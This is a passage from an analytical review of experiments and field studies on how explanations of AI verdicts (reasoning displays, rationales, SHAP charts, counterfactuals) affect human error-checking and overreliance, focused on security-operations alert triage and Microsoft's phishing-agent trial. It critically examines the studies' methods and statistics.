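An analyst can do well on some of these four measures and badly on others. In the sign-in case with ten failed MFA attempts from Romania, an analyst might call the agent's trace clear, notice that it miscounts the attempts, and correctly escalate the alert. The same analyst might expect the agent to dismiss ten failed attempts from the user's home town, even though it labels any alert that mentions failed attempts malicious. Only forward simulation would expose this misunderstanding, because it compares what the analyst believes about the agent with what the agent does.

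### Four formats for school mathematics

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues compared plain text with three interactive displays in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025). They used school word problems with solutions of four to seven steps. Most solutions contained an error from one of nine categories, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step, a faulty unit conversion or an invented fact.

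The plain version presented the solution in ordinary paragraphs. The interactive text revealed one step at a time, and the pseudo-code version turned each step into a line of simplified program code. The graph showed quantities as nodes and the operations between them as lines. All three interactive versions gave each quantity its own color and kept the problem and a short summary beside the solution.

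The participants were 125 undergraduates, who each saw ten solutions in one format. They judged whether each solution was correct and named the faulty step if they thought it wasn't.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
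| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People did significantly better with each interactive format than with plain text on both accuracy measures. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats, so the experiment is good evidence for interactive displays but not for graphs in particular. The graph's advantage over plain text may come from the colors, the summary and the step-by-step controls, which the interactive text also had. No two formats differed significantly in how long people took.

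Nine of the ten solutions each participant saw were faulty, so someone who marked all ten as wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people. The scores for locating the faulty step are better evidence, since a random guess among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

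With plain text, the location score was 7.4 percentage points below the judgement score, but with the graph the gap was 0.4 points. Readers of plain text may sometimes have sensed that a solution was wrong without finding the faulty step. The gaps are approximate because the judgement score includes the correct solution, which has no faulty step to locate.

Each participant also saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a display leads people to reject sound reasoning. This gap matters more in a SOC, where a useful product is right most of the time. Analysts who rarely see an error may also check less carefully than students who saw one in nearly every solution.

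Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, locating errors and response time. Three different measures are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The main findings are based on separate statistics from comparisons between pairs of formats.

Participants' ratings did not match their performance. They rated the interactive text about as low as plain text for helping them understand the solution and find errors, although people using the interactive text did significantly better than those using plain text. They rated the pseudo-code most engaging and preferred the interactive text for future study. A vendor that chose a display by customer ratings alone could easily pick a different one than if it had tested how well people found errors.

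### Displays for longer reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought can run to hundreds of lines, whereas a seven-step solution fits on one screen. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to display long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the text into phases, such as finding a first solution and checking it, and summarized each one. One layout showed the phases as boxes that open to reveal more detail, and the other arranged them along a timeline. Both let readers click through to the original text.

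The researchers had also tried a graph of nodes and links, but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. In dense reasoning, the links crossed and readers had to search for the next step. The graph in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may therefore have succeeded because the solutions were short.

Eighteen people each read three pieces of reasoning, one in each of the two layouts and one as raw text. The problems were a school mathematics question, a logic puzzle and a question about dates in a passage of history.

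| Outcome | Raw text | Boxes | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries, from 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
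| Perceived workload, from 0 to 100 (median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

People estimated the share of checking much better with both layouts because both displayed that share. The better summaries and lower workload are more interesting, since they suggest that people can get the gist of long reasoning with less effort. The layouts did not help people judge whether the answer was right, but there was little room to improve because the questions were easy and almost everyone judged correctly from the raw text.

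Participants also rated how logically sound the reasoning was. The median was 5 out of 5 with the boxes and 4 with the other two displays. Felder and colleagues interpret the slightly higher ratings as a sign that readers assessed the reasoning better with the boxes. Since the reasoning was the same in every display, it is just as likely that the tidier display made the reasoning look more convincing.

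Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) added automatic error detection in *When the Chain Breaks*. Their system, ReasonDiag, splits a chain of thought into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims by searching the web and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. One diagram marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. Another groups the steps into sections and links premises to conclusions.

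Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two cases and then rated it out of 7. They gave it 6.25 for locating errors, 6.00 for judging correctness and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. These ratings are evidence that people liked the tool. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps people more than plain text does, but they had no group using plain text and did not report how many errors the participants found.

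The designers tested the detector separately on 13 chains of thought, which together contained 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim. Its precision averaged 0.306 and its recall 0.801, so it found most of the errors, but about seven in ten of its warnings were false. They chose this balance because a person can dismiss a false warning more easily than search the whole text for a missed error. This choice is reasonable for someone studying one case, but an analyst with a full queue already has too many false alarms.

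A diagram of dependencies can still expose mistakes that are hard to see in prose. In the second case, a question about baseball statistics, one participant traced the answer back to a figure that the model had first given with "I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as a fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it. A triage agent could likewise guess that a foreign address belongs to a company VPN and later state this as a fact. An analyst who saw the link between the two statements could check the address.

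How much reasoning a display can contain also depends on the company that made the model. According to Chen and colleagues, as of March 2026 OpenAI and Google gave developers only summaries of their models' reasoning, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave them the raw text. A triage vendor that builds on an OpenAI or Google model may be drawing its diagram from a summary, which can leave out steps even before the vendor's software simplifies it further.

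### Checking the argument and understanding the system

All three studies concern reasoning that people can check by reading it. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers took the errors from an existing dataset, and a language model built the displays from the finished solutions, so a participant who found every error would have learned nothing about how any model reaches its answers. The answer key for ReTrace also came from the text, so the "step where the model became confident" was the step where the text expressed confidence. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning accurately describes the model's underlying processes.

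ReasonDiag's links have the same limit. A line between two steps means a language model judged one sentence to be a premise of the other. It doesn't show that one step influenced the next. An analyst can use the line to ask whether the conclusion follows, but would need an intervention to find out whether the conclusion depended on that premise.

One ReTrace participant noticed that DeepSeek-R1 had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. A good display makes that easy to see, but resampling experiments like those of Du and colleagues are needed to test whether the later checking made the answer more likely.

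When a rationale is unfaithful, a clearer display could worsen an analyst's understanding of the system. In the invented phishing case, the card cited urgent wording, but the verdict depended on the sender's bad reputation. Suppose the vendor replaces the card with a diagram that leads from "24-hour deadline" to "pressure tactic" to "malicious". Because the diagram is easy to remember, the analyst becomes more confident that the agent will catch urgent messages from senders with clean reputations, although it would probably close those reports. The analyst would rate their comprehension higher but do worse at forward simulation.

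A suitable experiment would start with rationales already tested for faithfulness. Participants would see faithful and unfaithful ones, as text or as a diagram, and then predict the agent's verdicts on altered cases. None of the three studies included a prediction task. Felder and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal as a reason to think that explanations can help people predict a model's behavior, but they did not test this for their own displays.

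### When explanations increase overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's incorrect output, and underreliance means rejecting its correct output. An analyst who accepts every verdict from an accurate agent will usually be right, so high overall accuracy does not rule out overreliance.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to separate the two. In most of them, people first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Ten used an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which measures how people respond when their first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness:

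relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose an analyst and an agent each assess the same 100 alerts. Both are right about 70, only the agent is right about 20, and only the analyst is right about 10. After seeing the agent's rationales, the analyst corrects 15 of their 20 mistakes, a relative AI reliance of 75%, but keeps only 4 of the 10 correct verdicts that the agent contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 40%. The analyst's correct verdicts rise from 80 to 89, but the agent alone would have had 90, and the analyst has abandoned six correct verdicts. If those six alerts were real attacks, the agent's explanations may have led the analyst to dismiss attacks they had caught.

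Raees and Papangelis write that studies have often found explanations to cause overreliance. They list two common kinds, those that highlight features and those that cite similar examples, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. Other measures helped, including second opinions and cognitive forcing, which means designing the task so that people have to think before they accept the advice. In a SOC, that could mean asking analysts for their own verdict before showing them the agent's. This would take time on every alert, though, and saving time is much of the reason to buy the product.

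Diagrams may also mislead people more than text does. *AI Knows Best? (2025)*, a study of tutoring decisions, describes earlier work in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text. People were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. If a triage product generates its card and its diagram from the same account of a case, the two will usually agree, so analysts will rarely see a conflict that prompts them to question the AI.

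### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason for the mixed results. It treats overreliance as partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the AI is wrong, L is what the person loses by accepting a wrong answer, and c is the effort of a check that would reveal the error. Suppose an agent is wrong about 2% of alerts, and each wrong verdict an analyst accepts creates two hours of extra work for that analyst later. The expected loss is 2.4 minutes per alert, so a check is worth doing if it takes one minute but not if it takes ten.

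The experiments fit this account. When the researchers made the task harder, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's answer. Without an explanation, people had to do most of the task themselves to check a hard answer, so the explanation saved them effort. Overreliance rose when the researchers made the explanation harder to understand and fell when they offered a larger bonus for doing the task properly. Participants also gave up some of their payment to use an AI with more understandable explanations.

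Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty as harmful to appropriate reliance. This can be consistent with the first of these results, despite the apparent contradiction, because people may rely on the AI more as a task gets harder and still rely on it less with an explanation than without one.

A vendor can lower c by linking each claim on a card to the record behind it. If a card lists ten attempts from Romania and a click opens those ten entries, the check takes seconds. A longer diagram without links could raise c. Even with links, checking whether the Romanian attempts led the agent to its verdict would require rerunning the agent.

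L also differs between the analyst and the employer. A missed attack may cost the organization millions, but the analyst mostly notices how long the queue is, and so can have good personal reasons to skip a check that the organization would want done.

### Whether experts are less susceptible

Defenders of explanations can object that most of these results come from people and tasks unlike those in security work. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven of the studies simulated the AI. Someone paid a small sum to judge unfamiliar cases has less knowledge and less at stake than an analyst who will have to explain a missed attack. Raees and Papangelis also say that people without expertise in a task tend to rely on AI too heavily, especially when the task is complex.

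Overreliance may therefore be weaker among experts on realistic tasks, but direct evidence is mixed. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found conflicting results across 37 user studies on whether domain experts show automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's recommendations over one's own judgement. Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the factors that reduce appropriate reliance, citing work by Morrison and colleagues on explanations that can be wrong when the AI's advice is right, or right when the advice is wrong.

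According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people with more domain knowledge depend less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. An experienced analyst could reach a verdict from the sign-in records and treat the agent's rationale as a second opinion. An equally experienced analyst who sees only the summary card has much less evidence to work with.

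## Experiments with security analysts

Shortly before its phishing agent's general release, Microsoft tested it on people who do this work for a living. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes how 167 professional security analysts from outside the company each classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not malicious. Bono works for Microsoft. Chance decided which of three groups each analyst joined:

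| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What the analysts saw from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | The verdict, a short rationale and a statement of the agent's accuracy |

For each email, every analyst had a folder containing a screenshot, the source text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages and a safe copy of any attachment. The Aware group also got the agent's verdict on the main screen and its rationale in a text file in the folder. They therefore had much more evidence than an analyst who reads only a summary card.

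The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors to test the analysts with. He changed the verdict on ten malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached a rationale that the agent had written for a similar but harmless email. For example, he gave a message impersonating Microsoft 365 the rationale for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also gave five harmless emails a "malicious" verdict and a rationale taken from another email. He made sure that no detail in a substituted rationale obviously contradicted the email.

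Of each analyst's 25 emails, 23 had correct verdicts, four of them malicious and 19 harmless. The other two were an attack that the agent had supposedly cleared and a harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. Bono told the Aware group the resulting accuracy rates, which were 80% for "malicious" verdicts (four of five) and 95% for "not malicious" verdicts (19 of 20).

### Where the gains came from

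In normal use the product closes the reports it judges harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono calls this the resolve-benign protocol. He estimated its effect by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the others. By this calculation, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of analyst time as the Control group. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93:

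F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These match the two figures Microsoft quoted at the November 2025 release, although Microsoft omitted that "6.5 times more malicious alerts" was a rate per minute. Both figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on the 93 emails. Yet Bono writes that Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples are close to 80% for both precision and recall. At that accuracy, the gain in speed falls to 5.0 times and the gain in F1 to 48%. If, in addition, 20% of emails are malicious, instead of the 11.8% in the sample, the gain in speed falls to 3.1 times.

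Most of the gain in speed comes from emails that analysts no longer open. When 11.8% of emails are malicious, an analyst who opens only the emails a perfect agent flags will find about 8.5 times as many attacks per email opened as one who opens everything. Bono measured the effect of this shorter queue by applying the same calculation to the Blind group, who never saw a verdict. He attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the analysts' use of the agent's verdicts and explanations. Under his other assumptions, the smaller share ranges from 13% to 22%.

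No group saw verdicts without rationales, so the rationales could account for all of the 17% or none of it. The statement of the agent's accuracy may also have contributed.

The gain in accuracy also follows largely from the assumptions. Precision rose from 0.42 to 1.00 because an analyst whose queue contains only real attacks cannot raise a false alarm. With a precision of 1.00 and their own recall of 0.79, the Control analysts would have had an F1 of about 0.88.

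Bono's table of times must contain a labeling error. It lists 2.8 seconds per malicious email for the Aware group and 1.9 for the Control group, which is too short to open a folder and look at a screenshot. The numbers make sense as minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes add up to 50 minutes, close to the 50.5 the table gives for the "full corpus". The same sum for the Control group is 57.5, against 56.9 in the table. The "full corpus" column therefore seems to give the total minutes for all 25 emails, although it too is labeled as seconds per email.

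On this reading, Aware analysts spent 53% longer than Control analysts on each malicious email. They finished the whole queue about six minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bono takes the extra time as evidence that they investigated the flagged emails instead of accepting the verdicts without checking them. But the Aware group saw those emails in the first five places of the queue, when they were new to the task and may have been working slowly anyway. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order and would be a better comparison, but Bono does not report their times.

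### Wrong verdicts with borrowed reasons

Bono compared the analysts' errors by what the agent had concluded about each email. The Control group never saw the agent's conclusions, so its error rates indicate how hard the emails were to judge without them.

| The email and the agent's verdict | Aware analysts who answered wrongly | Control analysts who answered wrongly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
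| Attack, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Attack, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |

When the agent cleared an attack and gave a plausible reason, 46% of analysts (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of those working without the agent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 12 to 46 percentage points, so the effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain.

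This is stronger evidence of overreliance among experts than earlier work would suggest. Among the studies Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence was weak or absent when domain experts worked on realistic tasks from their own field. Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task with the evidence in front of them. Inexperience does not seem to explain their errors, since analysts with less than a year in the job caught more attacks than the others. Bono suggests this may be because junior staff handle more reported phishing.

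The rules of the trial gave analysts some reason to accept a "not malicious" verdict. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one on a harmless email. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a formula for the probability of an attack above which escalating costs less than closing:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

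With penalties of one and four points, the threshold is 20%. Bono had told the Aware group that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, so an email with that verdict had a 5% chance of being an attack. Unless something in the email looked wrong, agreeing with the agent was the better choice. It was also faster, and pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment on another kind of work, in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

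The same threshold helps explain why the Control group called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious. An analyst who thought an email was 30% likely to be an attack would score more points, on average, by calling it malicious. The points system therefore probably lowered the Control group's precision and made the agent's advantage look larger.

The content of the rationales may also have mattered. In Bono's example of a rationale for a harmless email, the agent cites consistent branding, an unsubscribe option and a lack of evidence of phishing, and dismisses the domain's unknown reputation. An analyst can check a claim that a link leads to a fake login page by looking at the picture of the page. A claim that nothing suspicious turned up is much harder to check, because the analyst has to repeat the search. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern in language models, which disputed false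 alarms more often than false assurances.

The borrowed rationales were certainly unfaithful, since the agent had written them about other emails. But each one came with a wrong verdict, so the trial can't separate the harm done by the rationale from the harm done by the verdict. When an agent really misses an attack, it bases its rationale on that email. That rationale might be more convincing than a borrowed one, or it might contain the detail that exposes the mistake.

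The order of the emails is another possible cause. Aware analysts first saw the five emails the agent had called malicious, then the attack it had wrongly cleared, mixed in with 19 harmless emails. Control analysts saw that attack at a random point in a mixed queue. A long run of harmless emails could have made the Aware group less alert. The Blind group's miss rate would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdict and rationale, but Bono does not report that either.

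### What the result on false alarms can support

Bono concludes that analysts did not uncritically accept "malicious" verdicts, partly because the Aware and Control groups made similar numbers of mistakes on the wrongly flagged emails. The trial was too small to establish this. Each analyst had one such email, so the comparison is between about 30 wrong answers from 56 people and 25 from 52. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −13 to +24 percentage points.

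If a wrong "malicious" verdict really raised the error rate by 15 points, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about one time in three. The effect would have to be about 27 points, nearly as large as the effect of wrongly clearing an attack, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

It isn't clear that analysts treated the two kinds of wrong verdict differently. A wrong "not malicious" verdict raised errors by 29 points and a wrong "malicious" verdict by about 6, but a rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07. The five harmless emails were also hard to judge, since nearly half of the Control group called them malicious without prompting.

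### Attacks in the closed reports

Bono responds to the 46% figure by saying that customers' analysts would rarely be in that position, because the product closes emails without review when the verdict is "not malicious." He argues that showing those emails to analysts would take a lot of time and give little protection, since the analysts would mostly agree with the agent.

The trial's figures allow a rough check of this argument. Suppose an organization receives 845 reports, of which 100 are phishing emails, about the proportion in Microsoft's sample, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. The agent would flag 80 of the attacks and close the other 20. If analysts confirmed 88% of the flagged attacks, the organization would catch about 70. If they also reviewed the closed reports, with the agent's verdicts and rationales visible, they would find 54% of the 20 missed attacks, or about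 11 more.

To find those 11 attacks, they would have to read about 745 closed reports. At 1.8 minutes each, that would take around 22 hours, or two hours per attack. They would also wrongly call about 100 harmless emails malicious. Many organizations would reasonably decide that catching ordinary phishing doesn't justify the time and false alarms, but others would gladly spend two hours to find a message aimed at their finance director. Since the review would find more than half of the missed attacks, "little protection" is a poor description of it.

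Bono also says that productivity rose without a loss of protection. When the agent was 80% accurate, average recall was 0.70 in the Aware group and 0.79 in the Control group. After he adjusted for experience, the difference was four points and not statistically significant. At the start of the paper, Bono gave a change of no more than three points as an example of acceptable recall. An estimated loss of four points, with wide uncertainty, does not show that the agent meets that standard.

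When reports are closed automatically, no analyst is misled by the rationale for a wrong "not malicious" verdict, but nobody looks for the attack either. Some other products work differently. Elastic's AlertZero, for example, lets customers require an analyst's approval before it closes each false positive. The analyst sees a proposal to close the alert and the evidence for closing it, which is similar to the situation in which Bono's analysts missed 46% of the attacks.

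A SOC can still reread a sample of closed reports to estimate how many attacks its agent misses. Bono's results are a good reason to hide the agent's verdict and rationale from the reviewers.

The trial did not test the visual reasoning trace. The analysts had only a text file, and Bono does not say how many opened it. He also did not ask them to predict the agent's verdicts, so the results show how the agent affected their decisions but not how well they understood it.

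### Confidence bars, rationales and counterfactuals

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining the same kind of recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor.

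The confidence display showed the AI's certainty as a bar and color shading. The written rationale went from an observation to a conclusion in two or three sentences. The counterfactual display stated what would have changed the recommendation. For example, the AI would have given the alert a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some of these displays had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid format showed a confidence bar and let the user open a rationale beneath it.

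| Format | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Rajhans reports that the counterfactual and hybrid formats each led to significantly more correct decisions than confidence bars or rationales alone. The difference between the counterfactual and hybrid formats was not significant.

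The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations helped. Participants might have been right 75% of the time with only the alert and the recommendation, in which case confidence bars and rationales made their decisions worse. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was right, so readers can't tell whether people followed good advice, rejected bad advice or did both.

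Each participant saw four alerts per format, so their score for a format could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Scores this coarse vary a lot by chance, so it is surprising that Rajhans reports an F statistic as high as 18.42 for the differences in accuracy. If every answer within a format had the same chance of being correct, averages like these would typically produce an F of about 3, which is barely significant. F would be higher if there were alerts that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong. In that case, some of the difference between formats might come from the alerts, because Rajhans describes rotating the order of the formats but doesn't describe rotating the alerts used with each one.

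The "trust calibration" score in this study comes from a questionnaire that asks how much people trust the system. That can't measure calibration, because calibrated trust is high when the system is reliable and low when it isn't. The hybrid format's score of 77.9 would be a bad sign if the AI was often wrong. Rajhans also calls the changed decisions under the hybrid format "justified", but counted every change, whether or not the new answer was right.

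Written rationales, the format most triage cards use, led to the fastest decisions. According to Rajhans, novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose.

The counterfactual display is the most relevant to faithfulness because anyone who can rerun the system can test whether the display is accurate. One participant called it "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model", but it also had the highest workload of the four formats. Asking participants to predict the recommendation before they moved a slider would have tested forward simulation, but Rajhans did not report such a test.

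### Adding an explanation to a verdict

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to show people the same verdict with and without one. *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026) describes such an experiment with 24 professional SOC analysts. The analysts judged 30 alerts with only the label from an AI network traffic classifier, 30 with the label and a SHAP chart, and 30 with the label, a SHAP chart and a counterfactual statement.

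Poinkar and Kazi report that both kinds of explanation improved accuracy over the label alone, and that adding the counterfactual raised accuracy by another 7.3%. They measured calibration better than Rajhans did, with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the analyst's estimated probability of an attack and the outcome, which is 1 for a real attack and 0 for a false alarm. Lower scores are better. An analyst who is 90% sure of an attack scores 0.01 if it is real and 0.81 if it isn't. The counterfactual improved this score by 0.089 compared with the SHAP chart alone.

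If these results hold up, they are direct evidence that explanations help security analysts decide. However, the paper does not give the accuracy for each condition, so readers can't see how large the benefit over the label alone was. Average time per alert fell from 47.3 seconds with the label to 15.4 with SHAP and 8.2 with both explanations, so people decided almost six times faster when they had the most to read. The explanations may have made further investigation unnecessary, or they may have persuaded people to skip investigation that was needed. Practice could also explain part of the change if everyone did the conditions in the same order, and Poinkar and Kazi do not mention varying it.

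The paper is also careless in describing the Warnecke study of attribution methods. It calls the study a comparison of SHAP, LIME and Anchors that found which explanations were preferred, but the study did not test Anchors or ask anyone which they preferred.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an older experiment with the same basic design, found no benefit. In it, 102 students checked a classifier's "alerts" about which people in census data earned more than $50,000. The students judged each record with the classifier's confidence score, then again with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the chart and 61% after.

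Weerts and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size, and they ruled out a change in accuracy of five points or more. Bono would need this kind of test to support his claim about rubber-stamping. Weerts and colleagues had 978 pairs of answers, whereas Bono had one answer from each of 108 people.

This result may not carry over to security work, because the students weren't experts and each record had only five features, which a person can take in without help. A chart that picks out the important ones might be more useful for an alert with fifty features. Still, in their written reflections, the students cited the confidence score as evidence more often than anything except the record itself. That should concern product designers, because classifiers' confidence scores are often inaccurate.

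### Choosing the evidence and the wording

Reducing the amount of evidence on the screen may help more than explaining it. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which features of a network alert to display. The 13 participants, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, saw either all the features or only those the assistant had chosen. Both conditions included SHAP charts, so the study varied the evidence shown but not whether there was an explanation. The display gave evidence for and against each type of attack but did not recommend an answer.

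Accuracy was 65.4% when people saw all the features and 86.5% when they saw only the selection, and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. In a third condition, people could switch between the two views, and accuracy was again 65.4%. That condition always came last, so fatigue may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

The samples were very small. Each person classified four alerts per condition, and the number of correct answers rose from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one type of alert, a harmless one that resembled an attack, which nobody had classified correctly with all the features. Singh and colleagues plan further studies with professional analysts.

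*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with junior analysts in a commercial SOC. The researchers first watched five analysts think aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions about an alert and did not examine all of the relevant evidence. The researchers then built a tool to help analysts collect evidence and tested it with four other analysts on 36 investigations. With the tool, analysts gathered more of the relevant information about real attacks, with fewer actions.

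The tool supports the analyst's own investigation and doesn't explain an AI's decision. It would suit a team that cares more about reaching the right verdict than about understanding the product. In an earlier study, Kersten and other colleagues found that following a fixed order of evidence raised junior analysts' odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. Analysts first checked whether the alert was relevant to the customer, then looked at related alerts and the affected machine's behavior, and finally at evidence of the attack itself. A triage product could arrange its retrieved evidence in the same order without claiming anything about what caused its verdict.

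The wording of advice may also matter. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage alerts in a simulated SOC with advice from an AI. Participants accepted assertive advice more often than hedged advice, and several cited the system's tone as a reason. The study also suggests that people who received a misleading recommendation early on kept overriding the AI after it had improved.

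These findings are tentative. Malamas and Koutras do not state how many people took part, and not all of them were professional analysts. They also write that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some could have seen a misleading recommendation earlier than others. The effect of tone would be easy to retest, since a vendor can make a language model's rationale more or less assertive without changing the verdict or the evidence.

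A vendor that asks analysts only whether they like a product will not detect this influence. Dropzone AI, which sells an AI investigation product, reports a controlled study in which one group of analysts used its tool and another investigated manually. Afterwards, 94% of the group with the tool viewed AI more positively, and all of them called the experience "efficient". Bono's analysts might have been just as satisfied with the rationales that accompanied the attacks they missed.

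## Deployments, interviews and surveys in security operations centers

In an experiment, the explanation is usually on the screen or a click away, and participants have little else to consult. An analyst on shift has a queue of alerts and many other tools, and can ignore the explanation. Researchers have studied what analysts do with explanations at work by logging their clicks, observing them, and interviewing them.

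### The Sandia pilot

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, added an explanation tool to software that a large company's security team already used. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues presented the results in 2022 in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*. The security team had 11 analysts, who took week-long turns as the main incident responder.

A classifier labeled PDF files and macros (small programs inside office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The tool used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to chart the ten features that contributed most to each label. The chart replaced an older display that was harder to read quickly.

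The researchers recorded analysts' clicks in the background for 36 days before introducing the tool and 43 days after. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. The analysts opened the old explanation in two of nine events and the new one in two of eight.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. Their data can't show whether this is true, because they recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether the analysts were right. Analysts agreed with it in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite label, and the remaining event was still under investigation. Each period had only two explained events, so even a good measure of accuracy would have shown almost nothing.

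The finding that analysts rarely used the tool is better supported, although it also comes from only 17 events. The published counts leave out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote. Those alerts account for most of the team's triage decisions and include any attacks the team wrongly dismissed.

Only one of the 11 analysts completed a questionnaire about trust. Yet *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), the researchers' earlier account, credits the tools with "increasing trust" in its abstract. The 2022 abstract describes increased trust only as a goal of the tools.

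The reasons for the low use are the most valuable part of the pilot. The classifier's label appeared in the incident tracking system, where analysts made their decisions, but the explanation was in a separate scanning program, inside a menu they had to expand. Some analysts also said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the researchers' one-day training session.

A better location for the explanation might not have been enough. Other defenses dealt with obvious malware automatically, so analysts mostly saw difficult files on which several detectors disagreed. To settle such a case, it was often quicker to look at the file itself, or at other displays that developers had designed with analysts' feedback, than to work out why one detector had chosen its label. The explanation also used ambiguous feature names, such as "pdf text keyword view", and had no link to the part of the PDF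 that had triggered the feature.

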